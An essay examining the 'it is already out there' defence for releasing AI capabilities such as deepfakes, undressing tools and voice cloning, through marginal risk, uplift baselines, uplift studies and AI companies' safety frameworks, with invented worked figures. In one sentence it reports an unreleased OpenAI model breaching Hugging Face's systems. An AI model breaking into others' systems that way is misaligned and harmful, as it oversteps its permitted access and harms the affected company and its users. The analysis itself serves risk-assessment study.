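# When Large Companies Release AI Capabilities That Already Exist

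## When a large company releases what small sites already offer

AI developers often defend a contested release by pointing out that people can already get the same thing elsewhere. This defence is common for software that imitates real people, such as programs that put one person's face on another's body, strip the clothes from a photograph, or speak in a voice copied from a recording. Companies also use it when they publish a model for anyone to download after a rival has published a similar one.

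An *incumbent* is a large, established company with many users and a known brand. A *fringe tool* is software that offers a capability outside the large platforms, and it is usually little known, awkward to use or disreputable. *Mainstreaming* happens when an incumbent adopts a capability that fringe tools already provide. An incumbent is not necessarily trusted. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid $650 million to settle a class action by Illinois users over its photo-tagging system, according to the June 2026 article *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle with Texas, which alleged that it had unlawfully collected biometric data.

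Meta has also used a mild form of the defence. When reporters asked about its plans to put face recognition into smart glasses, the company replied that "some products already exist in the market" (MacRumors, 2026) and promised a thoughtful approach to any launch. Elon Musk was blunter in January 2026, while his company's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised pictures of real people. He shared a post about the "millions" of other apps with similar abilities, according to a news report carried by Radio Royal.

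Other developers defend a release by predicting that the capability will spread anyway. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of his company's video generator Sora 2 that the internet would fill with fake video of people. In an interview quoted by Combs (2025) in *Innovation or digital deception?*, he said this was "just gonna happen" and saw some value in getting society used to it. The developer of DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, argued both that the capability already existed and that it would spread. He told the interviewer in ISPR's *This horrifying app undresses a photo of any woman* (2019) that anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials, and that "If I don't do it, someone else will do it". The prediction is the weaker defence because, even if it comes true, whoever releases first makes the capability available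 sooner, and people suffer any harm it causes in the meantime.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the defence looks like this:

1. Only the difference a release makes should count for or against it.
2. The capability is already available.
3. If a capability is already available, releasing it again adds no meaningful harm.
4. The company's version is in any case safer than the fringe one.

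The conclusion is that the release does no meaningful harm for which the company should answer, and may even do some good.

Premise (1) is a claim about responsibility, so no count of users or pictures could refute it. There is a decent case for it, because if a release leaves everybody just as safe as before, blocking it protects nobody and deprives people who would have used the product well. But somebody could accept every fact the company presents and still hold that the company should not make undressing software, even if others do.

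The other three premises are largely empirical, though words like "meaningful" and "safer" leave room for judgement. Premise (2) is often easy to support. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, trace open-source face-swapping models back to 2017 and count nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skill produce a fake within minutes. But they also found that viewers could often tell the results were fake, so an incumbent that brings a much better image model to the same task offers something new, at least to anyone who wants to deceive. The difference may matter less to the person in the picture, since Ding and Suresh document serious harm from obvious fakes too.

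Premise (3) has respectable support. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint product of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". Other AI companies' risk frameworks make similar comparisons. Tse and colleagues' wording is more careful than the premise, because a capability can exist without being cheap or accessible. They also warn that a change in where and how people deploy a model can alter its risk while its capabilities stay the same.

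A company that loses the argument over (3) can still fall back on premise (4), and sometimes the facts will support it. The face-recognition feature that Meta was considering would reportedly have identified people whom the wearer knew through a Meta platform, and perhaps strangers with public accounts on a site like Instagram, but would not have let wearers look up anyone they liked. That real restriction makes each use of the product less dangerous, but it does not settle how often people will use it.

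### How the technologies work

Face swapping replaces the face in a video while keeping the original expression and head movements. The classic method trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, on many pictures of two people, A and B. One part of the network, the encoder, learns to compress a picture of either face into a short numerical description. Two other parts, the decoders, learn to rebuild a face from such a description, one as A and the other as B. Because both decoders use the same encoder, the description comes to represent what pictures of the two people can share, such as pose, expression and lighting. To make the swap, the user compresses a frame showing A and feeds the result to B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression. This took many pictures, a good graphics card and patience. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note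 in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that tools of this generation, such as DeepFaceLab, required so much expertise that only a small number of skilled people produced sexual fakes with them, mostly of female celebrities. In later single-photo methods, the developer trains the network in advance on a great many faces, so it can extract the identity from one picture and apply it to new footage with no further training by the user.

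Diffusion models, which now dominate image generation, learn to remove noise from pictures. Developers add random noise to millions of photographs, in amounts from a light grain to pure static, and train the model to predict the noise so that software can subtract it. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure static and removes a little noise at a time, guided by a written description. The same process can edit an existing photograph. The software adds noise to the whole photograph or a marked region, and the model removes it according to an instruction such as "make the sky stormy", matching the light and perspective of whatever remains. Applied to someone's clothing, this process can produce a fake nude. The model has no information about the person's real body, so it fills in a plausible one. Sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, including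 AI-made ones, are called *non-consensual intimate imagery*.

Developers build voice-cloning tools by training a speech model on recordings of many people, from which it learns how voices differ in pitch, timbre and rhythm. Given a short clip of a new speaker, the model derives a numerical profile of that voice and can then read any text aloud in it. OpenAI's Voice Engine, developed in 2022, needed only the text and a single 15-second sample, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release*. OpenAI expected people to misuse it and held it back from wide release in 2024. Similar tools were already public by then. The startup ElevenLabs had opened a test version of its voice platform in January 2023, part of a new generation of tools that Fortune (2023) described as letting anyone imitate a voice with a few clicks. So large companies do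 not always release a capability, even when they could defend the release by pointing out that others already offer it.

The weights of a model, also called its parameters, are the numbers that training has set, and they hold everything the model has learned. Most large developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers send requests, so the company can refuse a request, keep records, close an account or repair a fault. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight model*. Meta's Muse Glimmer is a recent example, with 30 billion parameters and a permissive licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommended running it on one's own machine for privacy and lower cost. But the developer loses its controls over copies that people run themselves. Tse and colleagues explain that a small number of harmful training examples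 can undo a model's safety training, and that a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

### Capability, access and use

The word "available" in premises (2) and (3) can mean three things. *Capability* is what a person can do with software they have and know how to operate. *Access* is who can practically do it, given their time, money, skill, equipment and awareness that the software exists. *Use* is who actually does it, how often and to whom. Evidence that a fringe tool exists establishes capability, but premise (3) needs much more than that because harm comes from use.

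Face recognition in smart glasses shows how a large company could make an existing capability easier to use and more widely available. In 2024, according to MacRumors, two Harvard students identified strangers in Boston by using Meta's glasses with PimEyes, a face-search service. In principle, anyone could have done the same, but they had to think of it and combine the tools themselves. Meta's own app for the glasses has had more than 50 million downloads, according to Digital Trends, and by early 2026 it reportedly contained core components of a recognition feature that the company had not launched. Sarah Bargal, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, similarly told Combs that photo-editing software at first required some expertise, while Sora 2 required a few lines of text.

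Access can also be wider than the difficulty of the software suggests, because a person who cannot run a tool can ask somebody who can. This helps the defence. Cui and colleagues studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post a photograph and request a sexual fake of the person in it. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 such images and videos, and found that a small core of producers sustained the supply. Similarly, Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and republish it for ordinary users to download.

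The way people use a capability can change, as well as how much they use it. On the 4chan board, 55.8 percent of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Cui and colleagues attribute the shift partly to falling technical barriers. Some of the gap probably comes from where researchers looked, since MrDeepFakes, a site at the centre of the earlier work, allowed only celebrity targets. Still, a classmate or colleague is easier to target with a tool that needs one photograph than with earlier tools that needed hours of footage.

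A hypothetical case can hold capability fixed, but real releases seldom isolate these factors because large companies tend to improve a tool while spreading it. UTS (2025) reported a claim that one million people signed up in an hour when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in 2025, but the generator was also more powerful and less restricted than what came before.

Suppose a small website offers a program that swaps a face into a video from one photograph. Each month 2,000 people use it to make five videos apiece, and one video in ten shows somebody who did not agree to it. A messaging company with 500 million users then licenses the same program and adds it as a button. Because the company has a filter and its users mostly want to make jokes, only one of their videos in a thousand shows somebody who did not agree. The number of such videos still depends on how many people use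 the button, and it exceeds the website's 1,000 a month if they make more than a million videos a month.

| | Website alone | Button, 1% of users try it | Button, 0.05% of users try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users a month | 2,000 | 5,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Videos each | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All videos | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share made without consent | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Videos made without consent | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

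In the middle column, the company's version is a hundred times safer per video, so premise (4) is true, but the number of people harmed still rises at least tenfold. The last column uses assumptions more favorable to the company. If the website's customers all move to the button, the monthly total falls from 1,000 to 500. If none of them move, it rises to 1,500. The capability is the same throughout, so nobody can predict which of these outcomes will occur just from knowing that the website exists. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight models, accordingly includes a table of minimum evidence for a release decision, with separate entries for the substitutes each kind of actor already has and for the users a release would newly enable.

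Wider use also multiplies benefits. Nearly all of the ten million videos in the middle column are harmless, and presumably their makers enjoyed them. Mark Zuckerberg cites gains of this kind to argue for wide release in Meta's August 2026 letter, *The Future is for Everyone*. He commits Meta to "maximizing availability", by which he means making its AI easy to use, free or as cheap as possible, and widely distributed. He also argues that society is safer when everyone holds powerful tools than when a few institutions do. This is a serious argument, but it differs from "it is already out there" because it works only if the release reaches people whom existing tools have not reached. A company that counts those people when it estimates the benefits has to count them when it estimates the harm.

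## How AI companies measure the difference a release makes

Under premise (1), only the difference a release makes should count, so somebody has to measure that difference. Several large developers have published methods for this in their safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers a company tests for before a release and what precautions it will take if it finds them. It is partly right to object that these companies count only what a model newly enables a person to do, and ignore how many people will do it. But both this objection and the defence it attacks conflate quantities that can vary independently.

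### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

*Absolute risk* is the total expected harm, with nothing subtracted for what already exists. *Marginal risk* is the expected harm that a release adds over a stated *baseline*, the state of the world used for comparison. *Counterfactual uplift* is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

A simple model shows how these relate. Suppose that n people a year attempt some harmful act, that a share s of them succeed, and that each success does an amount of harm h. The absolute risk is n × s × h. With 0 marking the baseline and 1 marking the world after the release:

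marginal risk = (n₁ × s₁ × h₁) − (n₀ × s₀ × h₀)

Uplift in this model is s₁ − s₀, the increase in the success rate. If the release changes neither the number of attempts nor the harm of each success, marginal risk is uplift multiplied by n and h, so uplift is the right thing to measure. If the release leads more people to try, uplift leaves out the effect of the additional attempts. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 attempts a year succeed, for 100 successes. A release that raises the rate to 12 percent adds 20 successes. If it also triples the number of attempts, the total rises to 360, an increase of 260, even though uplift is still two percentage points.

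Companies have decent reasons to measure the risk a release adds (marginal risk) instead of the total (absolute risk). Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that a comparison can still be meaningful when the totals are uncertain. Under a similar principle in European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. However, anyone who looks only at marginal risk will not notice when it is small but absolute risk is intolerable.

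### Choosing a baseline

The same model can provide a large uplift or none, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose 30 percent of novices can complete some dangerous laboratory task with a new model's help. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed at the baseline | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 5% | 25 points |
| The tools of a fixed past year | 6% | 24 points |
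| Tools anyone can get today | 22% | 8 points |
| The company's previous model | 26% | 4 points |
| A competitor's model | 30% | 0 points |

Each of these five baselines corresponds to one used in practice. In 2024, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor. Evaluators also sometimes compare a model's performance on a task with a human's, which shows how capable the model is but not how much it would help anyone. Competitors' models are the most contentious baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to this comparison, openly or by implication.

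A fixed baseline is less convenient for a company than a moving one. If a model is compared with what was available in 2021, a capability that a rival released in 2024 still counts as added, no matter how many people now have it. When the baseline is whatever is available today, each rival's release raises it and shrinks the measured uplift of the next model. A company's claim that "our model adds no significant risk" is therefore incomplete unless the company names its baseline.

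### How an uplift study works

The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment. Researchers recruit people with similar training and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and ordinary tools, such as internet search, but only one gets the model. Judges who do not know who had the model then score the results, and the difference between the groups' average scores is the estimated uplift. Assignment is random because, if participants chose their own group, more able or motivated people might choose the model and score higher even if it didn't help them.

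Researchers have to choose the control group's tools carefully, because those tools are the baseline. For instance, search engines now often answer questions with AI, so a team that wants to recreate the tools of 2021 has to remove those answers. A study with few participants can easily miss a moderate effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" in a small study is inconclusive. For dangerous subjects, researchers also can't test the real task, so they may score a written plan even though what matters is whether anybody could carry it out.

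Two experiments published in early 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) cited both in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and added that information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack. The models in those experiments were far weaker than today's, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

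Companies that release models every few weeks cannot run an experiment with human participants for each one. OpenAI relies first on automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would be a warning sign. It checks these tests with slower methods, such as expert testing and laboratory studies. Its biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) directs testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, and to treat the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker might achieve.

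This is a sensible way to look for the worst that one person could do, which matters for a biological weapon because a single success could be a disaster. It works poorly for fake nudes, because nudifying programs are already so easy to use that nearly everyone who tries will succeed, and s can hardly rise. Most of the change in harm will come from how many people try and how widely what they make spreads. An experiment cannot detect a change in the number who try, because the researchers decide who gets the tool and tell everyone in the study to attempt the task.

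### Where the current usage comes from

Much of the present talk of marginal risk in AI goes back to Kapoor and colleagues, who were writing about open-weight models. Some of the same researchers had already urged, in a policy brief of December 2023, that people compare such models with closed ones or with pre-existing technologies, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records. The 2024 paper turned this advice into six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse:

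1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Work out how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps rest on the idea that restrictions should depend on the risk a model adds. An open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, withholding the model protects nobody. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Developers of open models cannot monitor what people do with their copies, so a law that made them responsible for every later use would be very hard to obey. Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to fund better research first, and to consider further measures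 if the marginal risk proved significant. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and judged six of the analyses incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

The "it is already out there" argument is weaker for non-consensual intimate imagery. Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to it and found that open models added considerable marginal risk, even though the existing risk (step 2) was already substantial. People had long made such images in Photoshop, face-swapping tools were popular, and users of one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But people could adapt open models to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared an adapted model, non-experts could use it much more easily than Photoshop. Defence also looked hard because the models could run on a laptop or phone, although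 platforms could still remove images and act against models tailored for the purpose.

Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper did the most to establish marginal risk as a standard, counted convenience as part of that risk. Someone who says that undressing software adds no marginal risk because Photoshop exists is using the term more narrowly than they did.

Their other worked example supported release. They judged that open models then added little risk in the automated discovery of security flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools and partly because defenders could use the models too. They stated that this assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attack and defence. A finding of low marginal risk should therefore be dated, because its assumptions may stop holding. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, as able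 to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

Kapoor and colleagues also did not think that such a finding settles whether to release a model. Their steps do not include a way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or to assess the downsides of holding a model back, and they do not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

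### What the companies wrote down

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant capability, and the harm must be both severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI (the most advanced models), "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of existing tools.

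This test is much broader than the charge implies. If a few skilled criminals can already carry out an attack a hundred times a year, at $10,000 a time, and a model would let unskilled people do it a million times for pennies, the risk qualifies. The capability already exists, but the outcome at that scale, by those people and at that cost would be new. A company also could not exclude the risk by pointing to a rival's frontier model, because the comparison leaves out frontier AI.

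However, OpenAI uses this criterion to choose which categories of danger to track, and it has chosen three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It judges particular models by capability thresholds, called High and Critical, whose wording is sometimes narrower. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021. Read literally, that phrase excludes part of what makes a new tool convenient. Real novices have to learn that the tools exist, find them and perhaps pay for them, and a model that spared them only this trouble would show little uplift over unlimited access. Help with using the tools would still count, because access doesn't give novices the skill to use them.

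For cybersecurity, OpenAI names no baseline year. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. One of the risks OpenAI associates with this threshold is a greater volume of the attacks that already occur, so the criticism that the company counts only new abilities is false for cybersecurity.

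OpenAI's rules can also require a new assessment when a model's abilities have not changed. Releasing the weights or adding significant features can trigger one if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. At a later stage, when OpenAI's internal advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider the risk from other companies' models. The company may also, on certain conditions, relax its safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.

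OpenAI is revising the framework, which dates from April 2025. Most of the text goes back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the document. It was still applying the framework's thresholds in September 2026, when Astra became its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

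In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it meets new legal requirements. The framework keeps the wording of the biological threshold, including the 2021 baseline. But it also commits OpenAI to considering a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards, and it defines several dangers partly in terms of lower barriers to entry for malicious people. Both phrases concern who will use a model as well as what it can do, but they are vague. OpenAI doesn't specify how much more protection a given increase in distribution would require, whereas it sets the scores for its capability tests in advance.

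Meta's wording comes closest to what the charge describes. Its February 2025 framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model meets the critical threshold only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. An attacker could use either, so the attack would still happen if one of them were unavailable. Read literally, the definition puts neither model over the threshold. Meta may not read it this literally, and Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how the company applies the definition in practice.

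Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, also from February 2025, compare a model with existing tools. Amazon asks whether a model would help people with weapons or hacking materially more than published research and existing tools, including internet search, already do. This tests only uplift, so the charge is fair in Amazon's case. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, expressly including open-weight models, so its baseline rises whenever somebody publishes a better one. But Microsoft also weighs social and institutional factors that affect whether and how a danger becomes real, which lets it consider at least some of what an uplift study misses. Both frameworks were current in October 2025, when Williams and colleagues compared them.

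### Harms too small to count

The tests above hardly ever decide whether a company may release face-swapping, undressing or voice-cloning software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An undressing tool would fail this criterion however new it was, though it could meet the other four. The route to harm is plausible, because researchers have documented it. Somebody could surely design a test of the capability. The harm is hard to remedy, since nobody can recall copies of a picture once it has spread. Whether the risk is net new is debatable. DeepNude appeared in 2019, before OpenAI's example year, but a chatbot that made such pictures free for millions of people might qualify on scale and cost. The charge that OpenAI weighs uplift but forgets about reach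 is therefore wrong for this kind of product, because under this framework OpenAI weighs neither.

The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but those figures apply to a single incident. A hundred thousand voice-cloning frauds against different families are not a single incident, whatever their total losses. Making a capability easier to use and more widely available tends to multiply harms that are individually small, which a single-incident threshold will generally miss.

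OpenAI reasonably explains that it sets the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. A committee trying to prevent a pandemic probably should not also review minor features such as photo filters. OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. In practice, this means setting product policies on what customers may do, enforcing them with filters, and investigating people who break them.

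Persuasion is an example of a danger that OpenAI moved into product policy. In April 2025 the company stopped evaluating how persuasive its models were, by which time recent ones had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society at large. It said it would rely instead on its ban on political campaigning with its products and on its investigations of influence operations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has a part to play but denied that this excused OpenAI, and quoted the company's original Critical threshold, which described content able to move "almost anyone" to act. The objection seems right about that extreme case, since a model with such power could do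 severe harm, but it is weaker when applied to the models OpenAI had in 2025.

OpenAI has since partly restored persuasion. "Harmful manipulation" is one of the four categories in the 2026 document, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no capability tiers for it. The company argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the effect of a propaganda campaign depends on how many people see it, which no test of a model in isolation will reveal. But that also means capability tests are the wrong tool for harms that depend on reach, and monitoring finds such harms only once they have begun.

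Product policies also set no level of expected harm at which the company would decline to launch a product, whereas the frameworks do, despite their gaps. A rule against fake nudes, for example, only tells customers what they may not make. In 2024 OpenAI judged the expected harm high enough to hold back Voice Engine, even though similar tools were already public, but neither of its frameworks gives outsiders a threshold for checking the next decision of this kind.

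## Why equal capability need not mean equal harm

Premise (3) of the defence holds that releasing an available capability again adds no meaningful harm. The amount of harm depends partly on n, the number of people who attempt the harmful act, and n is itself a product of three things: the size of the population (P), the share who know of a suitable tool (k), and the share of those who try to do harm with it (t). With s as the success rate and h as the harm of each success, this gives:

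expected harm = P × k × t × s × h

If two tools are equally capable, the same person would succeed equally often with either and do the same damage, so s and h are equal. But premise (3) needs the whole product to stay the same, and k or t could differ even when capability is equal.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has 10 million people, and a fringe website will undress any photograph. Two percent of the population, or 200,000 people, know about it. Five percent of those, or 10,000, use it on a picture of somebody who has not agreed. The software always works, so they make 10,000 fakes, one each. (All these figures are invented.)

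A large company then builds an equally capable version into its app, and 60 percent of the population, or 6 million people, hear about it. Only 1 percent of them misuse it, since people who notice a feature in a popular app are presumably less keen to do so than people who went looking for a disreputable website. But that is 60,000 people, including all 10,000 of the website's former users.

Without safeguards, the number of fakes rises sixfold. But the uplift is zero if the comparison assumes everyone could have used the website, because the website would have given them the same picture.

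Now suppose that the company's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts. If everyone they block gives up, the total falls to 6,000, and the company can truthfully claim to have reduced the harm by 40 percent. But 9,000 of the blocked people used the website before. If they all go back to it, the total is 15,000, which is 50 percent more than before the release.

| | Website alone | Company, no safeguards | 90% blocked, all give up | 90% blocked, former website users go back |
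|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who know of a tool | 200,000 | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| People who try | 10,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Fakes from the company's version | 0 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Fakes from the website | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

Let s be the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. If blocked people give up, the total is 60,000 × s, which equals the original 10,000 when s is one in six. The release therefore reduces harm only if the safeguards stop more than five attempts in six. This becomes harder as the company's reach grows. If 600,000 people try, the break-even value of s is one in sixty.

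If the blocked website users go back, there is no such break-even point. The total is then

60,000 × s + 10,000 × (1 − s) = 10,000 + 50,000 × s

which is above 10,000 whenever anything at all gets through. Every former website user ends up with a fake one way or the other, and the newcomers' fakes come on top. The increase can still be small. If only 1 percent of attempts get through, it is 500 fakes, and somebody might argue that the product's benefits outweigh them. But the company could not claim that its release reduces harm.

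The truth probably lies between these extremes. With 90 percent of attempts blocked, the release reduces the total only if fewer than four in nine of the blocked website users return to the website. Voice cloning offers some evidence on how many would. The example also assumes that h is fixed, which is doubtful when the company owns both the tool and the platform where people see its output, as with Grok on X.

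### What uplift experiments hold fixed

Uplift studies mainly measure s. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the standard measure be people's performance with the AI divided by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the AI makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well. The paper defines uplift as the advantage that "a determined user" gains over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Such a user has already decided to try. In the example, the ratio for the company's unprotected version is 1, even though the number of fakes rises sixfold.

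*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that was the largest public experiment of this kind when it appeared. The trial gave 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core steps, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is also consistent with AI having no effect.

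Those models are long out of date, but the design still shows what such experiments hold fixed. The researchers paid all participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. They supplied the laboratory, trained everyone in using AI and, for the group that had AI, switched off the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Everyone in that group therefore knew about the tool, and everyone in both groups had agreed to take part. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) similarly relied on staff paid by the hour for most of its written tasks.

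The Boston trial contains a hint about willingness. Participants could choose which tasks to work on, and those with AI started more of them. Their confidence in the AI fell over the weeks, while participants without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Someone at home considering something dangerous is more like the second group, because they have an opinion of AI but haven't used it for the task. If that opinion is enough to get people started, a famous model could raise t without raising s.

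A randomised experiment is not meant to show who would have chosen the tool, so none of this is a mistake. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) tells researchers to state which people, tasks and settings their results apply to, and to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration. It also criticises organisations for using the word "uplift" in contradictory ways. OpenAI, for instance, has used it to mean a model's improvement over earlier versions. In that sense, "no uplift" describes the model's performance relative to those versions rather than its effect on people.

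A better control group would help a little. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving it whatever tools its members would typically have, and if nobody told those members about the fringe website, some would fail to find it. The study would then record a positive uplift. But it would still instruct everyone to try, and a person told to undress a photograph will search harder than someone who had never thought of doing it. A company could measure t directly by showing a feature to a random tenth of its users and counting the misuse. Companies routinely test harmless features this way, but testing undressing software would harm the people whose photographs were used.

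### Conditions for the total to stay the same

Williams and colleagues looked at a closely related argument, that a company may weaken its safeguards once a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. They set out three conditions needed for the total risk of misuse to stay the same.

One assumption is that people with bad intentions already know that the rival's model would help them. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because information about which models are dangerous is often not public. A would-be attacker may use the best-known model, even if it is less capable than an obscure one. If the company behind the well-known model drops its safeguards, an attacker who would have failed may succeed, even though a better tool was already available.

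These people must also be able to switch to the rival's model easily. Williams and colleagues think that they usually can, but not always, since moving from a hosted service to an open-weight model can take hardware and technical work. An incumbent's users often don't need to switch, because they already have the app.

Finally, there must be no complementarities, meaning that a bad actor can do nothing with two models together that they couldn't do with one. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths. For example, someone might use a fringe program to digitally undress a person in a photograph, then use a large company's video generator to animate the result. The combination could do more harm than either tool alone, even if neither is better than others of its kind.

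Williams and colleagues do not present their list of conditions as complete, and mainstreaming requires another. Their conditions concern people who already intend harm, but premise (3) also requires that the release not give anyone the idea of causing harm. Many of the 50,000 newcomers in the example made a fake because the button was there, and would never have searched for an undressing tool.

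Accidents require no bad intentions, and Williams and colleagues point out that the harm they cause grows with the number of people exposed. Their examples include bad health advice and conversations that damage a user's mental health. Suppose that two companies' chatbots each give dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations. If the second company's launch leads to 50 million conversations a month that would not otherwise have happened, it adds about 500 dangerous answers a month. If those conversations move over from the first company's chatbot, it adds none. The second company can therefore cite the first chatbot in its defence only to the extent that its users would have been talking to that chatbot anyway.

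### Time as the price of misuse

One published model does give convenience a precise role. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out the argument that a hypothetical developer might make to show that its AI assistant is safe enough to release. They describe misuse with two curves. The *time-cost curve*, p(x), is the probability that a novice succeeds after spending time x on an attempt. The *willingness-to-pay distribution*, f(x), describes how long the people who try are prepared to keep going. With N attempts a year and damage D from each success:

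risk = N × D × ∫ p(x) f(x) dx

The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries, whether they give up early or late.

The developer calculates this risk first without the AI, then with the AI and its safeguards. The uplift is the second figure minus the first. To measure how much the safeguards would slow an attacker, the developer pays testers to seek answers to a set of dangerous requests and records how long they take to get past the refusals, filters and account bans. The calculation adds this delay to the time the work itself would take.

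Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people a year attempt something terrible, and that half give up after one month and half after six. Without AI, the one-month people never succeed and the six-month people succeed 10 percent of the time, which makes 5 successes. With an unprotected AI, the rates rise to 8 and 30 percent, which makes 19 successes. If the AI has safeguards that take four months to get around, the one-month people get no use out of it. The six-month people get only two months of help, which gives them, say, a 14 percent chance, so there are 7 successes. The protected release therefore adds 2 successes a year, compared with 14 for the unprotected one.

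This is a good way to represent convenience, because an AI that only saves people time still raises the risk. But Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that the number of attempts, N, is fixed at 100 and that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. They keep N fixed even when they simulate somebody publishing a trick that defeats all the safeguards. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. A developer could do this for N by entering a higher number for the world after the release, but it would need an estimate of how many new people would try, which the testers cannot provide.

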